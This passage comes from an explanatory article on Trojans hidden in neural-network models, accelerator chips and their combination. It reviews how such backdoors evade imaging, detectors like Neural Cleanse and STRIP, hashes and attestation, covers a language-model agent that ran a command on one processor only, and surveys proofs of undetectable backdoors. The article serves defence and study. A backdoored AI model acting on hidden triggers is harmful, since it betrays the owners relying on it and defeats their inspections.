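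Their detection method checks whether another cell type fits a picture better than the type named in the layout file. It found all the changes in the original test, including the three the earlier program had missed, but raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. It does no better than chance at telling apart pairs of cell types with identical vias. To show that this limitation matters, they altered two or three cells in the layouts of a small processor so that it no longer enforced its access restrictions. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and the change was permanently active, so a functional test that tried a forbidden access would have revealed it. Hiding the change behind a trigger would require altering many more cells.

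A designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine types involved from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Designers must leave the cells out before manufacture, so a customer can only ask the supplier whether they did.

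### Changes in the doping

A foundry can also change how a transistor behaves without altering its outline or its wiring. To make silicon conduct usefully, the foundry implants traces of other elements, called dopants, and their type and amount in each region determine how the transistor works. The wrong dopants can leave a transistor stuck on or off, even though an ordinary electron-microscope picture shows the vias and wires exactly where the layout file puts them. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues on Trojans of this kind, which can escape both optical inspection and conventional electrical tests.

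Some electron-microscope techniques reveal differences in doping, and they might also distinguish some of the lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good dopant images of an entire chip to be costly and hard to obtain, and recommend the technique only as an extra layer where the required assurance justifies the expense. Altering the doping also takes more access than swapping cells, which an attacker can do by intercepting the layout file. It may require visible departures from the foundry's normal process or the help of several employees.

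### The chips that nobody opened

The chips that a laboratory images are not the ones that the customer installs, which matters if the foundry altered only part of a batch, as in the bank-card scenario. Suppose that it altered k chips in a batch of N, and the laboratory opens n chips from the batch at random. The probability that it opens only clean ones is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips from N. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 have the Trojan and the laboratory opens 3, this is (95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 86%. For a 95% chance of opening at least one altered chip, the laboratory would have to destroy 45 of the 100. If only one chip has the Trojan, it would have to destroy 95.

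If a laboratory opens three chips from a very large batch and finds no Trojan, up to 63% of the other chips could still contain one, at 95% confidence. By the 3/p rule, the laboratory would have to open about 300 chips and find them all clean to rule out a Trojan in 1% of the batch. These figures also assume that the laboratory never overlooks a Trojan in a chip it has opened, which is optimistic given the three missed changes at 28 nanometres.

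A method that leaves the chip intact could examine every unit. X-ray and infrared imaging both leave it intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that they currently need a particle accelerator as the source or give too little detail. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* uses magnetic fields instead. The researchers placed a thin diamond on a working FPGA. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents beneath it in one to five minutes, with pixels about 6 micrometres wide. A program then grouped the maps without labels showing which configurations had a Trojan. It could separate those with a Trojan from those without when the trigger circuit made up at least 0.5% of the logic.

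The pixels are far too coarse to show individual cells, so the result is closer to a side-channel measurement than a picture of the layout. The researchers had to remove the FPGA's packaging to get the diamond close enough, though they expect the method to work on intact chips. They tested only added circuits and excluded changes to the doping.

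## Trojans that appear only when model and hardware are combined

Some Trojans need both the network and the accelerator to work. If the owner of the face-recognition lock sends the network to one laboratory and the accelerator to another, and neither finds a Trojan, the lock may still contain one.

A network could respond to the yellow square by making one activation unusually large while still giving the correct answer. An accelerator could output the site manager's name whenever that activation is unusually large. The table shows the result when a stranger wearing the square comes to the door.

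| | Ordinary accelerator | Altered accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Door stays shut | Door stays shut |
| Altered network | Door stays shut | Door opens |

One laboratory runs the delivered network on its own computers (bottom left of the table), and the other runs its own network on the delivered accelerator (top right). Both would see the door stay shut even if they happened to try the yellow square. A tester can see it open only by running the delivered network on the delivered accelerator and showing the combined system the square.

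### A smaller network hidden in the weights

In 2018, Li and colleagues designed Hu-Fu, a Trojan divided between model and chip. The attacker trains some of the model's weights to also work on their own as a smaller network that gives wrong answers. The chip normally uses all the weights and gives correct answers. When a signal inside the chip switches the Trojan on, the chip uses only the smaller network.

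In normal use, the original network classified 91.79% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and the altered one 91.78%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Once triggered, the system confused aeroplanes and cars 92.6% of the time, while its accuracy on the other eight classes fell only slightly. A version for a different style of accelerator was 91.61% accurate in normal use, and its attack succeeded 70.4% of the time. On photographs of 1,283 people, the triggered system swapped two chosen people every time.

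Ordinary software uses all the weights when it runs the network, so the smaller network never acts alone, whichever photographs a tester tries. The tester could look for it by switching off groups of weights, but would have to guess the right group, and a clean network also makes mistakes after losing many of its weights. If the other laboratory happened to activate the signal while the chip was running a clean network, the network would probably become less accurate in general without misidentifying any particular stranger as the manager.

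Li and colleagues estimated from a simple simulation that the change to an FPGA accelerator needs one extra wire and one logic gate. They measured accuracy but did not report trying a Trojan detector on either the model or the hardware.

In the simplest version, the signal comes from a wire connected to a pin. Amgain and colleagues object that the attacker then needs physical access during the attack, which is largely infeasible for remote hardware. The objection is weaker for a door lock, because the intruder is already beside it.

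### A clean model on an altered chip

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke et al., released 2023, published 2024) describes an accelerator that swaps weights itself, leaving the supplied model untouched. The researchers tested it on a real FPGA with a network that reads traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, a patch covering 6.25% of the picture made the system read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time. Replacing up to 100 weights raised this only to about 83%.

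Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at around 94%, the same as for the clean model after conversion to the chip's 8-bit numbers. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. A face-recognition network might need fewer substitutions, since changing five weights was enough in a software experiment with a network that recognises 2,622 people.

A laboratory that inspects this model will correctly conclude that it is clean. A laboratory that tests the chip by running it is also likely to pass it, because the substitution happens only while the chip runs the model the attacker chose.

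Testing the right model on the right chip may also miss the Trojan if the customer does it too early. The Trojan contains no replacement weights when the chip leaves the factory, and the attacker loads them later. Until then, the system gives the right answer even for a picture with the patch. The customer would have to repeat the test while the system is in use, especially after software updates and maintenance visits.

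### HAMLOCK

HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, alters both the model and the chip. They tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch. The altered networks gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images in software, and to between 93% and 100% with the altered hardware.

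Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. A customer who has the original network could notice a drop that large, but one who downloaded only the altered network would have nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also ran six detectors and, for comparison, tried them on DFBA, an earlier Trojan carried entirely by the model's weights. The table gives detection rates for the two methods that judge a whole model and AUCs for the four that look for triggered images. BBCal, which the researchers chose because it is newer than STRIP, also needs only inputs and outputs.

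| Detector | DFBA | HAMLOCK's network alone | HAMLOCK's complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| MNTD | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| IBD-PSC | 0.98–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 | Not tested |
| TED | 0.89–0.99 | 0.47–0.51 | Not tested |
| STRIP | 0.48–0.63 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.45–0.52 |
| BBCal | 0.4–0.5 | 0.49–0.58 | 0.37–0.60 |

Neural Cleanse looks for a small mark that changes the network's answer, but the patch does not change the answer of HAMLOCK's network. However, Neural Cleanse and MNTD also missed every DFBA model, so their failure on HAMLOCK is not evidence that splitting a Trojan makes it harder to find. The results for IBD-PSC and TED are better evidence, because both easily detected DFBA's triggered images but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK's.

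IBD-PSC and TED examined the network in ordinary software, where the patch is harmless, so in a sense not flagging it was correct. The test confirms that the model alone contains nothing for them to detect, but it doesn't measure how they would perform on the altered chip. There they would need access to activations that a finished device normally keeps hidden.

STRIP and BBCal got a fairer test, because the researchers also ran them on the complete system, where the patch does cause wrong answers. Both still scored near chance. STRIP depends on the trigger still working after the tester blends the picture with others. Blending makes the patch fainter, so it may no longer produce an activation large enough for the chip to react to. But STRIP did little better on DFBA, so the hardware is probably not the main reason it failed.

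Amgain and colleagues concede that Neural Cleanse could easily reconstruct HAMLOCK's patch if the patch changed the network's answer. The patch does change the answer on the complete system, but they did not try a trigger search there. A sealed device would not provide the gradients that Neural Cleanse uses. The tester could search by trial and error, but the chip reacts only when an activation crosses a threshold, so the tester might not be able to tell from the answers whether the search was getting closer.

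An attacker can make the search even harder by using a trigger with more than one part. In one experiment, the chip required two patches, one in each bottom corner of the image. The attack always worked with both patches and never with only one, so a method that builds up a trigger from partial successes would find none to use.

A customer might hope to remove the signal from the model by retraining it. After fine-tuning and pruning, which removes neurons that seem unimportant, the attack still succeeded between 89.5% and 100% of the time. (The paper's text says 100% in every case, but its results table has the lower figures.)

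### Is HAMLOCK's hardware undetectable?

The paper's abstract calls the hardware half of the Trojan undetectable, but Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests, so they did not measure how often detection fails. They argue that detection would be difficult because logic testing would need too many inputs to reach the rare internal state that activates the Trojan, side-channel analysis often needs special sensors on the chip, and the extra circuit is small enough for normal manufacturing variation to hide it.

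Their power figures are estimates from chip-design software, for circuits that monitor either one neuron or three.

| Network that the accelerator runs | Accelerator's power | Extra power, one neuron | Extra power, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.70 milliwatts | 1.14% | 3.39% |
| LeNet | 51.60 milliwatts | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 186.70 milliwatts | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The monitoring circuit uses the same amount of power in every row, so the percentage depends on how much power the accelerator uses. VGG-16 is a much larger network than LeNet, but its accelerator uses about a seventieth as much power as LeNet's. Amgain and colleagues attribute this to the VGG-16 accelerator's highly optimised, compact design.

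If normal power use varies by 5% from chip to chip, a tester would need about 37 golden and 37 suspect chips to detect a 3.4% increase, but about a million of each to detect a 0.02% increase. The claim that the Trojan is undetectable is therefore plausible for the two larger accelerators and doubtful for the smallest. The researchers targeted small devices with tight power limits, where an extra circuit makes the largest relative difference.

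Imaging could also reveal the circuit if the foundry added it to a trusted layout. Puschner and colleagues planted 16 additional logic cells across the layouts of four chips and found all of them. HAMLOCK's circuit has several gates, and a laboratory would need to notice only one. But if the chip's designer is the attacker, the layout already contains the circuit and will match the silicon.

### Ordinary hardware that activates a Trojan

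Some Trojans in models become active when the customer takes normal steps to prepare the model for use or runs it on a different kind of processor, so an attacker does not always have to alter the chip.

One such preparation is quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. Suppose the lock opens if three numbers add up to more than 4. If each number is 1.4, the sum is 4.2 and the lock opens, but if each is rounded to 1, the sum is 3 and the lock stays shut. A customer who scans the full-precision weights and then installs the quantised ones has therefore scanned a different model from the one installed at the door.

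Chen and colleagues cite four peer-reviewed studies of models that gain a backdoor when quantised, including *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), both from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The accelerator in *Evil from Within* requires quantised weights, so customers of small devices may be unable to avoid quantisation.

Compilation can have the same effect. ImpNet, an attack described in a peer-reviewed 2024 paper, used a tampered compiler, whereas Chen and colleagues used official ones. They ran four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, on their Trojaned models before compilation, and the scores resembled those of clean models.

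A customer might try to catch such a change by comparing the compiled model with the original. On ordinary test images, the two versions gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time for both Trojaned and clean models, so the few disagreements would not have distinguished Trojaned models from clean ones.

The Trojan can also depend on one compiler setting. In one experiment, the trigger worked 99.79% of the time with a certain compiler on a graphics processor. With five other combinations of compiler and processor, it worked about 10.8% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. A laboratory that tested the model with any of those five combinations would have missed the Trojan.

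Different processors can also produce different results from the same model, because they add up long lists of numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 graphics processor returns about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905. Such differences rarely matter, but a model that scores two labels almost equally can output one label on the A100 and the other on the H100.

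Researchers made image classifiers that gave a chosen photograph different labels on two processors. The attack worked in roughly 94% to 100% of attempts on average, excluding one pair of processors whose arithmetic was identical for the network tested. The models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy. For some models, running the A100 GPU in a mode that lets several users share it changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work.

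This attack is narrower than one triggered by a yellow square, which anybody can wear. The attacker has to choose the exact photograph in advance, and the success rate fell as the researchers added more photographs to the same model, though it stayed above 50% with up to four. A camera at a door never takes exactly the same photograph twice, although the effect survived small amounts of random noise.

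Processor-dependent Trojans could also mislead an investigation. Möller and colleagues consider a company that develops on small processors and uses larger ones in production. If the production system makes a suspicious mistake, an engineer who reruns the same picture on a development machine may get the correct answer and blame the mistake on a temporary fault.

Their paper is a preprint, but peer-reviewed work supports its starting point. Möller and colleagues reported at the 2025 ICML conference that they could find inputs on which the same model gives different answers when run with different mathematical software.

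*Weight2Shell* (November 2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a similar effect in a language model that can run commands. Researchers loaded model files with identical cryptographic fingerprints on a Mac and on an A100, then sent both the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" through Codex, a program that lets a model act on the user's computer. The Calculator application opened when the model ran on the Mac, but when it ran on the A100, Codex replied politely and opened nothing. The model contained no instruction to check the name of the device.

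CertiK traced the difference to how the two systems handle extremely small numbers. The researchers doubled 4,096 such numbers, each either 2^−130 or −2^−130. The A100 returned the correct result every time, while the Mac always returned zero. Opening Calculator is harmless, but a command that deletes or uploads files would use the same permission. CertiK's own demonstration has not been peer reviewed, so it is best read as evidence that the effect is possible, not as a measure of its reliability.

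### Testing the product as the customer will use it

CertiK advises auditing the model where it will run. For the lock, this means testing the quantised and compiled model on the delivered accelerator, with the settings the owner will use. A result for one configuration may not hold for another. If a supplier offers three processors, two compilers and two levels of precision, there are 12 configurations to test.

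Small settings can also affect whether a Trojan works. Many systems, for example, process several images together in a batch, which can change the order of the arithmetic. When Möller and colleagues varied the batch size, some of their Trojans still worked almost every time, while others almost completely stopped working. Results from testing photographs one at a time may therefore not apply to a system that processes 16 at once.

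Testing the complete product covers the bottom right of the table at the start of this section, but the tester still has to search for a trigger, such as the yellow square, and usually with fewer tools. Amgain and colleagues say that examining the weights inside a finished device is practically impossible, for example because an FPGA's configuration is usually encrypted. A customer with both the model file and the device should test the file with white-box methods and the device with black-box ones.

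Customers can also fine-tune the model before using it. After a single training step on clean data, between 0% and 6% of the processor-dependent Trojans still worked, depending on the type of network. Fine-tuning was less effective against the compiler-dependent Trojans. In three networks, Chen and colleagues used it to reduce the Trojans' success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% in clean models. HAMLOCK largely survived retraining, and fine-tuning the model cannot remove a Trojan from the chip.

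### Comparing the device with trusted software

Differential testing runs the same inputs through the device and a trusted software copy of the model, then compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, so the inputs can be unlabelled photographs or even random patterns, which makes it easy to run millions of comparisons. This method can expose HAMLOCK because the altered network gives the right answer in software and the wrong one on the chip.

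The tester still needs an input that activates the Trojan, so the 3/p rule applies here too. Photographs alone will not activate Hu-Fu's pin signal.

The accelerator in *Evil from Within* may be an exception. Once the attacker has loaded the replacement weights, the chip uses them for every picture, with or without the patch. An ordinary picture's label rarely changes, but its scores may change slightly. The chip works with 8-bit numbers that behave like whole numbers, so adding them in any order gives the same total. A software copy that reproduced the chip's rounding exactly should match its scores exactly, and a repeatable difference would be suspicious even on pictures without the patch.

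The customer would need access to the scores and full documentation of the rounding. Warnecke and colleagues do not report trying a comparison with software, and they say suitable methods for such combined testing do not yet exist.

The software copy has to use the quantised weights. In the traffic-sign network, quantisation alone lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so the original and quantised versions must give different answers for at least 29 of every 1,000 pictures. A single difference caused by a Trojan would be easy to overlook among those differences.

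### A second chip and shuffled weights

The owner could continue the comparison after installation by putting accelerators from two independent suppliers in each lock. The door would open only if both recognised the same person. The owner would not have to guess the trigger, because the attacker would present it when trying to get in. If only one chip had HAMLOCK's circuit, the other would still classify the attacker as a stranger, and the door would stay shut.

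This protection depends on the suppliers being independent, but chips from two brands may contain the same third-party circuit block or come from the same foundry. The protection also fails against an ordinary software-level Trojan, since both chips would run the same bad model. Rounding differences would sometimes make the chips disagree even when no Trojan is present. If this affected one photograph in 1,000, a lock with 200 visitors a day would wrongly refuse someone about every five days. Such errors would be easier to tolerate at a building entrance than in a vehicle that has to decide at once.

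Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the model's parameters before they reach the accelerator, which can be done without changing the network's answers. Their Trojan uses where weights arrive to identify which ones to replace, so after shuffling it would no longer find the right ones.

Shuffling might also separate HAMLOCK's signal from the circuit that detects it. But Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the software that assigns neurons to parts of the chip, and that software could restore the connection. Even when shuffling stops a Trojan from working, it can't show whether the chip has one, and the customer would have to keep shuffling for as long as the chip was in use.

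Warnecke and colleagues also discuss open chip designs, which outsiders can check, and trusted chip factories. Amgain and colleagues hope that future design tools will compare the compiled model's path through the chip with the hardware layout. These measures all depend on the product's makers, so a customer can ask for them but cannot apply them to a finished lock.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

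A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, lets a customer check that a model has not changed since the publisher released it. A digital signature shows who approved that hash. Provenance records can also describe how the publisher made the model and what went into it.

These checks establish a file's identity and history but don't show what its weights do. A conference abstract from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, makes this point about several current signing schemes. The speakers built a 136-kilobyte backdoor for a Cisco security model and report that it passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison.

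A matching hash is no guarantee of matching behaviour either. CertiK's files were identical on both machines, and only one machine opened Calculator.

Remote attestation applies the same idea to a running device. A protected component records which software and model the device has loaded and signs the record with a secret key. This could help a customer who rents a model over the internet, because the provider would have to prove that it was running the agreed model and configuration. The customer could then be more confident that tests of that configuration apply to the service.

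Attestation does not examine the chip's circuits. The record would list the clean model that the device loaded, even if the accelerator replaced 30 of the model's weights a moment later. Two chips with the same model number could produce equally valid records even if a foundry had altered only one of them. A designer who planted a Trojan in the chip may also have built the component that signs the record.

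## Proofs that some Trojans cannot be detected

A better detector might catch a Trojan that another misses. Cryptographers have looked for Trojans that no detector of a given kind could catch. They describe detection as a game between an attacker and a tester, and prove that the tester can hardly do better than guess. Each proof makes assumptions about the model, the attacker and the tester that may not hold for the product a customer receives.

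### The guessing game

A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee honestly trains a network for the face-recognition lock. On tails, the referee runs the attacker's procedure, which produces a Trojaned network and a secret key for making triggers. The tester receives the network without the key and has to say how the coin landed. The tester may know exactly how both procedures work.

A guess is right half the time, so the tester's advantage measures the improvement on that:

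advantage = |2 · P(correct) − 1|

The tester's advantage is the share of Trojaned models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. If half the models are Trojaned, a detector that catches 88% of Trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models is right 91.5% of the time, and its advantage is 0.83. A tester with zero advantage flags Trojaned and clean models at the same rate, so it learns nothing from the test.

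A Trojan is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the model can detect it almost no better than by guessing, and white-box undetectable if the same is true of testers who also have the weights. Most of the proofs are computational and cover only efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A tester with unlimited time might still detect the Trojan. Statistical undetectability rules this out as well, because the honest and malicious procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models.

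Suppose honest training can produce only three networks, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The attacker's procedure produces the same three with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. The tester does best by calling A clean and C Trojaned, and either answer works equally well for B. This strategy is right 52.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.05, and more computing cannot improve it. Statisticians call this 0.05 the total variation distance between the two procedures.

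"Almost no advantage" describes how the advantage shrinks as the network grows. The strict version requires the advantage to eventually fall below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, where n is the network's size. A weaker version requires only that it approach zero. An advantage of 1/ln n meets the weaker requirement but is still 0.16 when n is 512. Neither version gives a figure for a network of a particular size.

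### Triggers that work like signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. A dishonest company could later sell applicants a small change to their applications that guarantees approval. The company controls the whole training process, and the bank can test the finished network however it likes.

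The first construction uses digital signatures and can put a Trojan into any model. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message. Secure signature schemes require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

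The Trojaned model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature of the rest. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the normal answer otherwise. To find an input that triggers the Trojan, a tester would have to forge a signature. Access to the weights does not help because they contain only the public key. Random testing and gradient-based trigger inversion both fail unless the tester can break the signature scheme.

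The tester may still be able to show that the model has a Trojan, because the proof covers only black-box testers. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the model may find the signature check. A face-recognition network has no obvious need for a signature check, so a customer who found one could reject the lock without seeing a trigger.

Records of past attacks would not help the bank much either, because someone who has seen many triggered applications still cannot make a new one. Fine-tuning may also fail to remove the Trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and further training by gradient descent does not change it. A customer who tried to adapt such a network to new data would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

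The attack suits a loan application better than a camera-operated door lock. An applicant can type exact figures into a form, but the pixel values in a camera image change with the light and the angle. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile, though they did not test this on real images.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable but gives the attacker much less control. The attacker chooses only the random numbers that the training algorithm uses. The customer can choose the algorithm and the training data, and can inspect the data, the weights and the random numbers afterwards.

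The proof covers networks with one hidden layer. That layer's weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look just as random but follow a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some Trojans cannot be detected in two kinds of network. For one, they assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For the other, they assume that it is hard to solve a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which is to tell whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates.

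If each vector has 512 coordinates and the hidden direction involves 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10^38 possible sets of 22. A clever method might avoid trying them all, so this count does not prove that the problem is hard. However, computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists when the extra variation is small enough.

The proof shows that any efficient detector could also be used to solve the hard problem. The solver would use the vectors from the problem as the network's random weights, finish the training and run the detector. If the detector reported a Trojan, the vectors would contain a hidden direction. If the problem is as hard as assumed, no efficient detector can find these Trojans, including detectors that nobody has invented yet.

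Undetectable Trojans also limit what a certificate of robustness can guarantee. Suppose an honest training method always produces networks that small changes to an input cannot fool. If an undetectable Trojan exists for that method, an attacker can produce a network that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones, but that can be fooled by a small change to any input.

The assumption about the network is harder to accept than the one about cryptography, because developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether a Trojan planted in the starting weights could survive full training.

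It is also unclear how much the attacker gains. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that outsiders can efficiently outperform the owner of the lattice-based Trojan without knowing the secret. The tester could not detect that Trojan, but its owner would have no more power than someone searching for ordinary adversarial examples. A single triggered input can also reveal the secret, because the same change works on every input.

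### Deeper networks and pretrained models

Later papers have extended the proofs to networks closer to those in use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, covers some deep networks and language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, covers pretrained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors in a class of deep networks can be statistically undetectable.

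| Construction | Networks covered | Testers who fail | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Efficient ones with query access | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Efficient ones with the weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Networks and language models that contain obfuscated circuits | Efficient ones with the weights | Secure obfuscation is possible |
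| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Efficient ones with the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer and restrictions on the later ones | All, including those with unlimited computing | None that is unproven |

Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. In the third construction, the clean models must also contain obfuscated circuits, because otherwise a tester could identify the Trojaned models by looking for such circuits. Few honest suppliers would have a reason to include them, so a customer could refuse any model that has them. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe these constructions as far from practical.

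### What counts as a clean model

Choudhary and colleagues leave most of the image network unchanged and alter some weights in its fully connected layers, where every input connects to every output. The altered weights contain a faint pattern hidden in random noise. Finding the pattern is a sparse PCA problem, so the proof can cover real pretrained networks, including vision transformers.

The guessing game also required a set of clean models. Nobody knows how likely honest training is to produce any given set of weights, so they took one honest network and added the noise without the pattern. They argue that these noisy copies give the same answers as the original, except in rare borderline cases, and that a sound detector must therefore pass them. No efficient detector can tell the Trojaned network from the noisy copies, so any efficient detector that passes the copies must also pass the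 Trojaned network.

That conclusion applies to a detector that examines only a model's behavior. A stricter customer can reject every network that contains added random noise, and will rarely reject an honest product if honest suppliers do not add such noise to finished networks. The theorem does not rule out a test that flags both the Trojaned network and its noisy copies while passing ordinarily trained networks. A customer with the publisher's original file could detect changed weights by comparing hashes.

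The accuracy results also count against the claim of undetectability. On photographs of house numbers, the clean ResNet-18 network was 94.3% accurate and the noisy copies matched it, but the Trojaned versions averaged 85.2%. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect would often win the game with an ordinary accuracy test. The proof allows this because it is about what happens as the layers become ever wider. The Trojaned vision transformers were harder to catch this way. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

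Choudhary and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger-inversion methods on ten Trojaned networks and ten noisy copies in each of nine settings. The average advantage was 0.12, which they call close to random guessing. The methods probably did no better than guessing, because advantage is never negative, so chance differences do not cancel out. With ten networks of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16.

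### A Trojan that is already in the clean model

The result of Bogdanov and colleagues holds against testers with unlimited computing power, but it covers a different payload. The key lets its owner change any input by a large amount, as the paper measures it, while the network's output hardly changes. In the main construction, every number in the input goes up or down by one. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, that change is almost invisible, and a door lock should treat the two pictures alike anyway. The Trojan would matter more for inputs where one unit is a large step.

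The network's first layer must multiply the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers and produce fewer numbers than it receives. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the idea on small pictures of clothing, but call this a proof of concept.

Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs. The attacker chooses the random matrix and one such pair together, while an honest developer chooses only the matrix. Even a tester who found a pair could not tell whether the developer had planted it. The clean and Trojaned networks differ mainly in whether the developer knows such a pair, which cannot be determined from the weights. An honest developer could also use knowledge of such a pair to prove ownership of a model.

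If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's maximum advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the layer reduces a million numbers to 100, the limit is 0.01, so the tester would be right about 50.5% of the time. If it reduces a 784-pixel picture to 28 numbers, the limit is 0.19, and the tester would be right about 59% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient tester can come close to this limit, so their Trojan does not meet the strict standard used in cryptography. They need unproven assumptions only to show that outsiders cannot find such pairs efficiently.

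### A limit that favours the tester

Other theoretical work identifies conditions under which a defender can succeed. According to Khilar, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that a defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(V · ε))

Here ε is the probability that an ordinary input makes the Trojaned model behave differently from the clean one. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. The symbol Θ omits a constant that depends on the details of the proof.

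The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the lock gives each visitor a score and opens if the score is above some threshold. For a single visitor, the threshold can be set to admit them or to keep them out. For two visitors who score 0.3 and 0.7, a threshold can admit both, neither or only the second, but it cannot admit only the first. The VC dimension of threshold rules is therefore 1.

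If the hidden constant is 1 and the Trojan affects 1 ordinary visitor in 1,000, the defender's confidence can reach 99.9%. For a family of rules with a VC dimension of 100, it falls to 90%. At a VC dimension of 1,000, the formula gives 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Rare triggers make random testing harder, but the formula favours the defender when the trigger is rare, because a simple rule cannot misbehave on one isolated input. If the honest threshold is 0.6, an attacker who wants to admit a stranger who scores 0.3 must lower the threshold to 0.3. The lock then also admits everyone who scores between 0.3 and 0.6, and if that includes a fifth of ordinary visitors, the owner will soon notice. An attacker who may affect only 1 visitor in 1,000 can barely move the threshold, so the stranger stays outside.

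But an attacker who could choose the stranger would pick one who scores 0.599, and the tiny change in the threshold would not look suspicious. A guarantee of this kind therefore holds only if the attacker's choice is limited, for example by choosing the trigger at random, whereas real attackers choose their own triggers.

The formula also leaves out computing time. Suppose a network has a VC dimension of one million and a trigger that occurs once in 2.4 billion inputs. With the constant again set to 1, the defender's confidence could reach 99.96%, but the calculation might be impossible in practice. The result can therefore be consistent with the cryptographic proofs, which apply to testers with limited time.

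Khilar adds that the paper has a positive result for decision trees, using a defence that involves reading the tree without running it. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a branch ends after 30 questions and each splits the inputs evenly, only about one ordinary input in a billion will reach the end. A tester can see this by reading the tree, but a neural network seldom has such readable branches.

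### Trojans installed through training data

Most attackers who poison training data cannot set the weights or the random numbers themselves. Kaneko argues in *Training-based backdoors are not cryptographic* (2026) that this prevents them from using the strongest constructions. Khilar summarizes the argument in two steps.

A Trojaned model needs a rule for recognising its trigger. If an attacker installs the rule through poisoned examples, training has to learn it from those examples, so the rule cannot be too hard to learn. Training can learn to notice the word "ledger", but it probably cannot learn to check digital signatures, because valid and invalid ones both look like random numbers. If training can learn the rule, someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

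The first step seems sound when an outsider contributes data to an honest developer. It does not apply to a dishonest supplier, who can write a signature check into the model or edit its weights directly. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example has such a supplier, so the two results do not conflict.

The second step needs more support. The attacker's examples show which inputs contain the trigger, but the tester has only the weights that training produced from them. Even if reconstruction is possible in principle, it could take too much computation for a large model. Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from small language models as an example of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar's method failed when the attacker changed the training objective to hide the trigger. That attacker controlled the training, so they could do more than supply poisoned data.

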